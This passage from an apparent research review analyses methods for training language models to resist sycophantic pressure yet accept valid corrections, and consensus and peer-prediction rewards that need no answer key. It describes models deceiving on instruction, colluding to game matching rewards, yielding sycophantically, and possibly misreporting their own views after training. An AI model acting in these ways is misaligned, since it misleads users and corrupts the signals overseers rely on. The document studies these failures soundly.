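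As written, the formula can reward a model more for refusing a correct answer than for accepting it, because it adds up scores instead of averaging them. A model that accepts a correct answer ends the conversation and scores 1, but one that refuses it scores 2 if its partner repeats the correct answer in two further replies. The trained models did learn to accept corrections, so pairs in which refusal scored higher can't have dominated the data.

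Pairs that reward resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some to leave equal numbers of each kind. They fine-tuned models on the preferred replies and then used direct preference optimization on the roughly 3,550 pairs. For comparison, they trained other models on only one kind of pair. The results for Llama-3.1-70B are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction |
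|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

In the first test, an adversary argues for a false answer over several rounds. The model trained only to resist does best here, but a model that ignored everybody would also do well. In the second test, the model receives the reply "I don't think so. Are you sure?" after every answer and must then give a final answer. The untrained model loses 33 points of accuracy, while the balanced one loses none.

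The last two columns come from a test in which half the dialogues challenge a correct answer and half correct a wrong one. Selectivity rose from 16 points without training to 49 with balanced training. Smaller models wrote the test dialogues, so the 70B model has to defend or give up answers that it might not have produced. These figures therefore aren't quite revision rates.

The resist-only model did badly even at keeping correct answers, although it was trained to do so. In some runs, it had learned to refuse to answer questions at all. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much one-sided training hurts when it works as intended, but all three models accepted far fewer corrections.

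Balanced training helped the smaller models less. Llama-3.1-8B's selectivity rose from −14 to 22 points, and nearly all of the gain came from better resistance. Mistral-7B kept more of the correct answers (53%, up from 25%) but accepted fewer corrections (59%, down from 66%), and it adopted misinformation almost as often as before.

### Mixed teams

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then paired Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered separately before the discussion, so the model that went first was also the first to read its partner's answer and have a chance to switch to it. On trivia questions, the untrained team was much less accurate when the larger model went first. The accuracy gap between the two orders was 82% of the gap between the two models when each worked alone. After balanced training of the larger model, that figure fell to 18%.

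The team result also held for yes-or-no questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning. The untrained team was right 78.5% of the time when the smaller model went first and 73.2% when the larger one did. With a trained 70B model, the figures were 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. Training removed the drop in accuracy when the larger model went first, but the trained team's best score was no better than the untrained team's best.

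The way the trained model persuades others is less encouraging. In a sample of 20 team conversations, it relied on some form of repetition in 11. Both it and its untrained partner often made claims such as "I am 100% confident", so training may not be the cause of those claims. But the scoring formula rewards a reply for what it gets the other model to say, whether or not its reasons are good or its stated confidence is accurate. A listener that trusted such claims would be misled whenever the speaker was wrong.

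### How the trained model decides

To find out when a trained Llama-3.1-8B gives up its answer, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to its decisions. They gave it six pieces of information: how much the untrained model's answers varied, how probable the trained model found each of the two competing answers, how confident each message sounded, and whether the new answer was correct. The statistical model predicted the decisions with 96.4% accuracy. Only the two probabilities had a significant effect, and they gave 95.9% accuracy by themselves. (This is most informative if the probabilities date from before the partner's message. Measured afterwards, they would come close to restating the decision.)

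The trained model therefore seems to compare its own answer with its peer's and choose the one it finds more plausible. This is a sensible way to use a peer, because models can often recognise a correct answer that they failed to produce.

The method can fail when the wrong answer is the more plausible one. Part of the misinformation test comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. On these questions, balanced training increased how often Mistral-7B adopted the false answer from 31% to 55%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 33% to 45%, though its runs varied widely. The 70B model improved, but by only 11 points, compared with 35 to 66 on the other three question sets. Other differences between the question sets may contribute, but we would expect this pattern if the models judge answers by their plausibility. That would be worrying for groups of models, since models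 that learned from similar text are likely to find the same misconceptions plausible.

Comparing plausibility also ignores who the peer is, and the balanced data give the model no incentive to take this into account. In those data, the other party is right in half of all disagreements, but real disagreements are rarely so even. If a model is right 90% of the time on two-option questions and an independent peer is right 70% of the time, the model is right in 79% of their disagreements. If the accuracies are swapped, it is right in only 21%. A model that learned to treat both cases as even would defer too much to the weaker peer and too little to the stronger one.

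### Bare pressure and real evidence

In balanced training, good and bad corrections both come with arguments. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who merely asserts an answer with one who supplies evidence. If the model's first answer is correct, the user replies "I think the answer is [wrong answer]" and "Are you sure?" The harmful revision rate measures what the paper calls unsupported yielding. If the first answer is wrong, the user supplies a reference note that supports the correct answer, and the beneficial revision rate measures what the paper calls rational updating. In a second version, the user presents the note's content as their own opinion ("I think ...").

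Before training, three of the four models tested gave up 50% to 74% of their correct answers, while Qwen3-8B gave up 17%. All four corrected between 54% and 64% of their mistakes when given a reference note. That share fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when the same content was presented as the user's opinion.

Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train three versions of each model, each on a different set of preference pairs. The first set rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, the second rewarded updating on evidence, and the third combined the two. The table shows the change in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. Updating has two figures, the first for the reference note and the second for the user's opinion.

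| Questions | Pressure pairs only: yielding | Pressure pairs only: updating | Both kinds: yielding | Both kinds: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| Maths (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

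On fact-checking, training a model to resist pressure reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned under pressure by about 33 percentage points, but also made it ignore good evidence. On obscure facts, the same training made the model better at both resisting pressure and accepting good evidence. This training therefore often makes a model stubborn, but not always.

Training on both kinds of pair improved every measure on three of the four question sets, but failed on maths. Across all four models, it improved one measure while worsening another in 7 of 16 cases. That count includes very small losses. The TruthfulQA test has only about 120 questions, so a 3-point drop there is about two questions. The combined data were also unbalanced, with 336 pressure pairs and 875 evidence pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used equal numbers. The imbalance may be why Llama-3.1-8B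 yielded more on maths.

Qwen3-8B often got worse after training. Training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four question sets, and training it on both kinds of pair did so on three, by up to 17.5 points. It had little room to improve because it rarely yielded before training. The training method also seems to be part of the reason. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on only the preferred answers from the pressure pairs, it yielded less on three of the four sets.

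### Do the two behaviours share a mechanism?

Ma and colleagues suspected that the two behaviours are hard to separate because they depend on the same parts of the network. For each behaviour, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the shift between the correct and the wrong answer, and listed the 50 that contributed most. The two lists shared between 38% and 90% of their neurons, depending on the model and the questions. Two random lists would share less than 0.03%.

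On average, the two kinds of message changed the model's internal state in similar directions, with a cosine between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Pushing the model away from one direction will therefore tend to push it away from the other.

This is reasonable evidence of overlap, but some of the overlap may have little to do with yielding or updating. Both measurements compare a conversation with a follow-up message to one without, so a neuron that responds to any second message, or helps produce whichever answer the model gives, could appear on both lists. Comparing against a neutral follow-up, such as the plain re-ask that Hu and Qu used, would show how much overlap remains after removing the effect of being asked again.

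If the directions overlap, one might subtract the shared part and steer the model with what is left. Ma and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, counting a setting as selective if it raised both updating rates without increasing yielding. Subtracting the shared part increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. The best setting for Llama-3.1-8B reduced yielding by 9.4 points and raised the updating rates by 4.5 and 1.5 points. The test was so small that these changes amount to about five, three and one questions. The researchers also picked this setting after seeing the results, and they call the experiment preliminary.

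Every reference note in the experiments supports the correct answer, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring bare opinions and accepting every note. The tests therefore can't distinguish good judgement from blind trust in documents. Hu and Qu found that wrong answers in retrieved documents already mislead models easily, and training on true notes alone could make that weakness worse.

### Simulated peers with a history

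*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) used peers instead of users. Its benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz with three to six other players. The model first answers each question alone. It then sees four earlier rounds of the quiz and the other players' answers to the current question. Those players may repeat the model's first answer or give the wrong option most plausible to the model. In a third condition, they give the correct answer if the model's first answer was wrong, and the least plausible wrong option if it was right.

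The three happen equally often, so a given player is correct about a third of the time. A reasonably accurate model gains little by listening to such players on a question with several options, so KAIROS rewards resisting them more than listening to them.

The players' "trust level" is also misleading, because it measures how often they agreed with the model in earlier rounds, not how often they were right. The simulation also chooses their current answer without regard to this history, so the history is no evidence of whether that answer is correct. Models responded to it anyway. When the players gave a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its correct answers if the players had never agreed with it before, and 54.0% if they always had. Outside the quiz, too, it is a bad idea for a model to trust peers because they agree with it, since this favours peers that make the same mistakes.

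Song and colleagues compared several ways of making models more accurate when they can see other players' answers. The untrained models averaged 52.4% accuracy. A prompt that encouraged independent judgement made no difference, and a prompt to reflect and revise lowered the average to 48.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers lowered it to about 45% and seems to have taught the models to copy the other players. The share of correct answers they kept fell by about 16 points, but when the other players were right, Llama-3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its mistakes, up from 44.1%.

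Reinforcement learning worked best. The method was GRPO, in which the model writes eight responses to each question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The most accurate variant, which averaged 60.7%, trained the model with other players present, let it reason freely, and rewarded correct answers with no bonus for staging an inner debate.

### Did the best method make models easier to sway?

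The paper's detailed results don't support its abstract's claim that the best method made models less robust to social influence than untrained models. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed when it saw the other players' answers, as a percentage of its accuracy when answering alone, averaged over four kinds of question.

| Model | Untrained | Best reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
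| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.1% | −4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11.0% | −7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −9.3% | −6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8.2% | −7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −12.2% | −9.4% |
| Average | −7.7% | −7.0% |

Only the smallest Qwen model lost more accuracy with peers after training, and even that doesn't prove it became easier to sway, because the loss also depends on how accurate a model is alone. Suppose a model keeps 80% of its correct answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones. If it is right half the time alone, it will also be right half the time with peers. If training raises its solo accuracy to 70% and leaves both rates unchanged, it will be right 62% of the time with peers, which is 11% below its solo accuracy. The loss grows because the model has more correct answers to lose and fewer mistakes to fix. Song and colleagues also report that after reinforcement learning, models corrected more of their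 mistakes and kept nearly the same share of their correct answers, within a point of the untrained level.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B once with other players present and once without. On a set of hard reasoning questions, both versions scored 86.5% when answering alone. When shown other players' answers, the version trained with other players scored 82.3% and the version trained without them scored 73.1%. A model can evidently learn to answer well alone without learning to handle its peers' answers.

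In the other comparison, the model trained only on questions it had first answered wrongly. On questions about social situations, its accuracy with peers was 45%, compared with 72% for the version trained on all the questions. It probably learned to abandon its first choice because that choice was always wrong during training.

### Large gains on safety, small ones on knowledge

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework called DuET-PD to test how models respond to three persuasive messages in a row. Each message claims that "the correct answer is actually" a given option, usually followed by an argument. The messages are misleading if the model's first answer was correct, and helpful if it was wrong. Somewhat more than half of the questions test academic knowledge. The rest test safety by asking the model to pick the one safe response from several.

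On the knowledge questions, even GPT-4o gave up 51% of its correct answers, while it corrected 85% of its wrong ones. (The abstract's figure of 27% accuracy under misleading persuasion also counts the questions that GPT-4o got wrong before anyone tried to persuade it.)

Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on replies written by GPT-4o mini. "Resist" training rewards the model for refuting misleading messages and then giving the correct answer. Their method, Holistic DPO, adds preference pairs that reward the model for acknowledging valid corrections. The table shows revision rates after three messages, including for some models trained on only part of the data.

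| Training | Knowledge: harmful | Knowledge: beneficial | Difference | Safety: harmful | Safety: beneficial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2.1 | 94.2% | 71.7% | −22.5 |
| Resist, 20% of the data | 72.1% | 92.3% | 20.1 | 13.6% | 64.8% | 51.1 |
| Resist, 40% | 24.2% | 50.2% | 25.9 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 8.4 |
| Resist, all | 6.6% | 14.4% | 7.8 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| Holistic, 20% | 84.3% | 96.5% | 12.3 | 24.6% | 86.4% | 61.8 |
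| Holistic, all | 73.5% | 89.4% | 15.9 | 14.0% | 70.3% | 56.4 |

A cautionary prompt helped little on knowledge tasks, where the model still gave up 94.8% of its correct answers. Holistic DPO reduced harmful revision on safety tasks from 94% to 14%, and the model accepted corrections about as often as before. However, the DPO-trained model still gave up nearly three quarters of its correct answers on knowledge tasks.

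A safe response is often recognisable from its wording, so the model could learn to prefer safe-sounding options regardless of who argued against them. Its accuracy on the safety questions before any persuasion also rose, from 72% to 89%. Correct answers to academic questions can't be recognised in the same way. The model got only 37% of these questions right on its own, and training on one set doesn't teach it the answers to another, so it has little knowledge to check an argument against.

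The smaller training runs complicate the case for balanced training. On knowledge, the model trained on a fifth of the resist-only data did better on both revision rates than the one trained on the full holistic set, which had about nine times as many training pairs. The untrained model accepted nearly everything, so a little training to resist helped. Training on more resist-only data made it refuse almost everything, while the holistic results changed much less with the amount of data. One-sided training can work, but the developer has to know when to stop, which requires tests that include good corrections.

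### What the training signal has to contain

All of these methods use correct answers to decide which changes to reward, because without them a model giving in to a mistake looks the same as a model accepting a correction. This limits the methods to questions with known answers. BASIL's fine-tuning used the model's own probabilities instead of an answer key, but any errors in those probabilities carry over into the training.

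Training also has to include both cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it. The resist-only models and the one trained only on its own mistakes show the problem with using just one kind. Including equal numbers of each is convenient, but it teaches the model that a disagreeing peer is right half the time.

None of the four studies gave the model peers whose reliability varied in a way it could learn to use. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't tell the models how accurate their partners were, and Tan and colleagues used an anonymous persuader. Ma and colleagues used only true evidence, and the histories in KAIROS didn't include information about accuracy. A model trained in these ways can learn to judge answers, but not how much to trust a particular peer.

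The remedy would be to tell the model each peer's actual accuracy during training. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two options and an independent peer disagrees. If the peer is right 95% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 17%, and it should switch. If the peer is right 55% of the time, the model's confidence should fall only to 77%, and it should keep its answer. A model rewarded for correct answers would then get more reward by using the stated accuracy than by only comparing how plausible the answers are. The training should also include false reference notes and groups of peers that copy each other, so that neither a document nor a majority is always worth following.

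Even this training would teach truthfulness more directly than honesty. A model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether it has been persuaded or is only saying what its partner wants to hear. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two cases. Holistic DPO goes further by training the model to say that the other party is right, in words that another model wrote. If the model still favours its old answer when it says this, the training has improved its accuracy by teaching it to misreport its view.

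## What does a model learn when agreement itself is rewarded?

Training a model to accept good corrections requires an answer key, and many questions don't have one. One substitute is a consensus reward, which a model receives for giving the same answer as other models or as other samples of itself. Another is peer prediction, which rewards an answer for how much it helps to predict what others say. All the models trained in the studies below are open-weight, and most have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Their peers are usually copies or repeated samples of themselves, and no user pressures them.

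### What matching pays for

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. "Yes" is correct half the time, each model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both answer honestly, they match 68% of the time (64% both right, 4% both wrong). If both always say "yes", they always match but are right only half the time. A reward for matching is therefore highest for answers that contain no information.

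Neither model gains by making this change alone. If one says "yes" to everything while the other stays honest, they match only 50% of the time. The risk is greater when both change together, and it depends on which questions they stop answering properly. If each says "yes" automatically to a random share q of the questions, they match at a rate of

0.68 − 0.36q + 0.68q²

If two models each say "yes" automatically to a share q of questions, chosen independently, the rate at which their answers match falls at first and rises above 68% only when q exceeds 53%. But if both say "yes" automatically to the same questions, matching improves from the start. Copies of one model are likely to find the same questions hard, so they are the peers most likely to drift toward automatic "yes" answers.

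### Training on the most common answer

Consensus rewards have nevertheless produced large gains in accuracy. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, and it works as follows:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program takes the most common answer as the label.
3. Each answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
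4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

The table shows how often a single answer was correct before and after training. AIME is a hard maths competition, MATH-500 is a broader set of maths problems, and GPQA consists of science questions with four options.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
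| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Surprisingly, this works on AIME even though the most common answer, which serves as the label, is often wrong. At the start of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's label was correct on only 37% of the AIME questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total, so most wrong answers didn't match a wrong label. For example, if the right answer is 50 and the label is 31, an answer of 12 correctly gets no reward.

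This can't happen with yes-or-no questions. If the label is wrong there, every wrong answer gets a reward and every right one gets nothing. Four options are only a little better, which may be one reason for the small gains on GPQA. Across the six models in the main experiment, accuracy rose by an average of 24 points on MATH-500 and 2 points on GPQA. (GPQA also depends more on knowledge, which a model can't acquire by voting with itself.)

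Some of the gain in maths may come from learning to finish an answer. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, the model wrote more on the easiest problems than on the hardest, so it probably often rambled until it reached the 3,072-token limit.

But the models did more than learn to reproduce their original votes. On another maths competition, this 1.5B model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its 16-sample vote before training. As the model improves, its votes produce better labels, which improve it further. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from its own votes as from the correct answers, and the gains carried over to benchmarks it had not trained on.

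### How a mistake becomes unanimous

Average accuracy can rise even when this training makes a model worse on some questions. Suppose one of the two models in the example is right 85% of the time on each of 90 questions and 35% of the time on each of the other 10, for an average of 80%. A vote over many samples is right on the 90 and wrong on the 10. If training makes the model always give the answer that wins the vote, its accuracy rises to 90%, but it now gets the other 10 wrong every time.

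The change also affects calibration. Before training, the winning answer gets 83% of the votes on average and is right 90% of the time, so agreement slightly understates the vote's accuracy. After training, agreement is 100% and accuracy is still 90%, so there are no longer any split votes that a user could have used to spot the ten questions the model gets wrong.

Drawing more samples would not fix those ten. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a majority label into chance variation from taking a limited number of samples and the bias that remains when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that identifying this bias generally requires outside supervision, so their method deals only with the chance variation. It makes smaller updates when the vote looks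 unreliable, and it matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

Other papers try to limit the damage. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which a popular false answer earns a reward and gains votes in each round, and interrupts it by checking answers with a tool, which adds evidence from outside the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. That should help when votes are split, but it can't catch a wrong answer that has strong consensus. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a majority label discards the rest of the vote, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same label.

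Such training is partly meant to make a model's outputs less varied, so less variety is not always a fault. In two runs that Zuo and colleagues count as failures, the outputs stayed highly varied throughout. A model that becomes more consistent because it makes fewer arithmetic mistakes has improved. But the reward is the same whether the model settles on the truth or on a misconception.

### Training on the outcome of a debate

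A majority can also come from models that have read each other's answers. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, call their method multi-agent consensus alignment (MACA). Three copies of a model debate a question, revising their answers once. Responses that end with the majority's answer count as good, and dissenting responses count as bad. The researchers tried several ways to train on these labels, including DPO, which gave these results:

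| Model | GSM8K, one agent | GSM8K, debate | MATH, one agent | MATH, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 23.0% → 43.9% | 49.6% → 58.5% | 7.7% → 23.5% | 32.4% → 42.6% |
| Llama 3B | 57.3% → 65.0% | 65.6% → 71.7% | 27.9% → 40.7% | 37.8% → 51.9% |
| Phi 4B | 67.3% → 76.9% | 79.6% → 84.7% | 34.6% → 34.6% | 44.4% → 46.7% |
| Llama 8B | 57.9% → 77.4% | 74.0% → 81.9% | 22.9% → 46.0% | 32.8% → 59.7% |

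The models could write only 256 tokens per response, so some of the improvement may again come from learning to be brief, although Samanta and colleagues report that the models still improved without the limit. Training models to copy the majority's reasoning was much less useful than training them to prefer it over the minority's. When Llama 8B was trained only to imitate majority responses, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 57.9% to 42.1%.

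Another advantage of preference pairs is that they require a disagreement. If all three copies give the same wrong answer, there is no dissenting response to compare it with, so the training doesn't reinforce the mistake. But some pairs still teach the model to prefer a wrong answer. If three models like those in the example answer independently, they split two to one on 48% of questions, and the dissenter is right in a fifth of those splits.

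MACA might teach models to conform, because its training prompts include the peers' earlier messages. A model could learn to check those messages or just to repeat the majority's answer. The trained models are also more accurate when they answer alone, without seeing any peers, which shows that they learned more than to yield. But they may also yield more easily. Testing this would require showing them a wrong majority and measuring the harmful revision rate.

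Training also made the models more self-consistent: repeated samples from the same model agreed more often. The largest increase that Samanta and colleagues highlight is 27.6 points on GSM8K, where the largest gain in one agent's accuracy was about 22 points. Agreement may therefore increase more than accuracy, although the two figures could come from different models.

### Paying for information instead of matches

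Economists designed peer prediction to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several participants answer a question without seeing each other's answers. A separate model, called the expert, then tries to predict one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another's. The participant whose answer serves as the clue is the source, and the one whose answer the expert predicts is the target. The source's score is

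log Pr(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Each participant plays both roles with every other participant, and its scores are added up. The expert has its own score, which is highest when it reports its true probabilities.

In the yes-or-no example, suppose the expert doesn't know the answer but knows how the two models tend to behave. Before seeing the source's answer, it gives each of the target's possible answers a probability of 50%. After seeing it, the expert gives a probability of 68% that the target's answer will match. With logarithms to base 2, the source earns log₂(0.68/0.5), or 0.44 bits, if the answers match, and loses 0.64 bits if they don't. On average, it earns 0.096 bits.

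| What the two models do | Accuracy | Answers match | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 80% | 68% | 0.096 bits |
| Both always say "yes" | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Both invert every answer | 20% | 68% | 0.096 bits |
| Both answer honestly, with errors correlated at 0.56 | 80% | 86% | 0.41 bits |
| One sees the other's answer and copies it | 80% | 100% | 1 bit |

If both models always say "yes", they get no reward, because the expert could have predicted the target's "yes" without a clue. Peer prediction therefore removes the main flaw of rewarding models for matching answers.

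The last row shows why the participants must answer separately. Copying scores about ten times as high as an honest independent answer, so using the same score in a group discussion would give models a strong incentive to conform. When models can't see each other's answers, they can't earn the score by copying and have to report something informative about the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues therefore tell the expert in their prompt that Alice and Bob are students answering "independently without seeing each other's response".

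When both models are wrong, their answers match, and each scores 0.44 bits, the same as when both are right. The fourth row uses the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured between the errors of three frontier models. The models in that row are no more accurate than in the first row, but they score four times as high. If the expert already predicted the shared mistake, the score would be lower, because the source's answer would add little information. The score is therefore most misleading when the participants share a misconception that the expert doesn't predict.

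In the slides for a talk about the method, Qiu and colleagues use an example to explain why knowledge should be rewarded. When a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, it turns four times, but most people say three. Somebody who knows the answer can often guess that others will say three, while somebody who says three is unlikely to predict that others will say four. An informed answer can therefore help an expert predict a less informed one, but not the other way round.

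### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Each participant has a private answer, which it can report unchanged or alter by some rule. If everyone reports honestly, no participant can raise its expected score by changing only its own reports. No other arrangement with this property gives any participant a higher expected score.

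The proof relies on the fact that processing an answer can't add information about somebody else's answer. Replacing every answer with "yes" destroys all the information, but inverting every answer destroys none, because an expert that knows about the inversion can undo it. Honest and inverted answers therefore both score 0.096 bits in the table, so honesty is one of the equilibria with the highest reward, but not the only one. However, a model can't increase its reward by starting to invert alone. If the other model stays honest and the expert treats both models' answers as honest, the inverting model averages −0.30 bits.

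The theorem also requires that a participant's report depend only on its private answer, but real models can use anything in the question. Suppose both models say "yes" when the question has an even number of letters and "no" otherwise. An expert that has learned this rule and can count the letters would predict both answers without help, so neither model would get a reward. An expert that can't count the letters but has noticed that the two models always agree would give a reward of a full bit per question. This could be a drawback of using a very weak expert.

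The second theorem allows participants and experts to have different starting beliefs, provided that all of these come from the same population and don't differ without limit. With enough participants (n) and experts (m), honest reporting is then nearly stable, in the sense that no participant can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own reports. This holds with probability 1 − δ if

m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

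Here I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be related to another's, L₀ limits how far beliefs can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. In the yes-or-no example, I₀ is about 0.45. Suppose beliefs barely differ, δ is 5%, and ε is as large as the average honest score (0.066, using natural logarithms). The theorem then requires more than 400 participants and as many experts. For free-form answers of up to 1,023 characters, it would require several hundred thousand of each, even with the other quantities unchanged. Smaller groups may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But we can infer little from the theorem about the training experiment below, which used four participants and one expert.

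Neither theorem covers collusion, in which several participants change their reports together. The slides also mention a problem with knowledge that only one participant has. If that knowledge has no bearing on anyone else's answer, reporting it earns nothing, so a model that alone knows the truth may have no incentive to report it. A large and varied group makes both problems less likely, but the slides describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

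### Repairing a model that had learned to deceive

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues combined several benchmarks into 37,079 questions, rewrote them to require free-form answers, and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy afterwards. They first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they tried to repair it:

1. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, one of them under instructions to deceive convincingly.
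2. An expert with only 0.135 billion parameters, SmolLM-135M, scored the answers by peer prediction.
3. The researchers trained the damaged model with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer preferred in each.

This method recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, and it worked better than having another model grade each answer from 1 to 10, even when the grading model had 7 billion parameters. A model about a sixtieth of the size of the one being trained provided the training signal without having the answers.

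The conditions were favourable, however, because three of the four participants had no instruction to deceive. High scores mostly went to answers from ordinary Llama copies, so the damaged model could recover by learning to imitate them. Training an undamaged Llama on the same kind of reward didn't seem to affect it much. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can pick out a lone deceiver and undo damage, but not that it can make an honest model more truthful.

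The method can fail when deceivers are no longer a minority. With Mistral-7B as the expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or three of the four participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, honest answers still generally scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's actual score with the score it would have got by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With the smaller expert, honesty scored higher on average in every group, as the first theorem predicts.

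To check whether the score simply rewards answers that resemble most of the others, the researchers used participants from different model families and groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The score still separated honest models from deceptive ones. The trend was the same for a model that had learned to mislead people through training on human feedback, rather than being instructed to. Resemblance probably still affects the score somewhat, because the expert predicts the full text of an answer, including its reasoning and style.

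### Peer prediction or a model judge

Qiu and colleagues argue that peer prediction gets better at exposing deception as the size gap between the participants and the expert widens. The judges they tested did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction worked even when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. They suggest that a weak expert can't answer the question itself and so relies more on the source, which makes an honest source more helpful and a deceptive one more damaging.

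The next table covers a different task, recognising correct answers. It shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was right, for four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
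| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, the answers that peer prediction scored higher were more often wrong. The 7B judge outperformed every peer prediction setup, so the case for peer prediction is strongest when no competent judge is available.

The rule that weaker experts are better is also not very reliable. In another test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. Averaged over six participant models, the honest copy scored higher 74% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B as the expert, 70% with SmolLM-360M and 58% with Qwen2.5-3B. When Qwen2.5-3B scored answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the honest copy scored higher only 44% of the time. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a few questions with known answers. That seems necessary given these results, and it means the method needs some checked answers in practice.

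The correlation between a topic's average score and its average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These figures describe whole topics, not single answers, but they are what one would expect if models share factual misconceptions more often than reasoning mistakes.

Two related methods use the same idea without this kind of reward. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* has several different models assess a generator's answers and scores their reports by how much information they share, without fine-tuning any of them. Anthropic's Internal Coherence Maximization searches for a set of model-generated labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another, then fine-tunes the same model on them. A consistent set of shared misconceptions could also meet these criteria.

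### Can agreement replace a checker?

These methods all depend on how well agreement identifies true answers when there is no other way to check them. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open-weight models of 4 to 235 billion parameters. The questions each had two possible answers and covered facts (BoolQ), common sense, expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE) and events after the models' training data ended. Each model answered each question 25 times, and the researchers also pooled the five models' 125 answers to each question.

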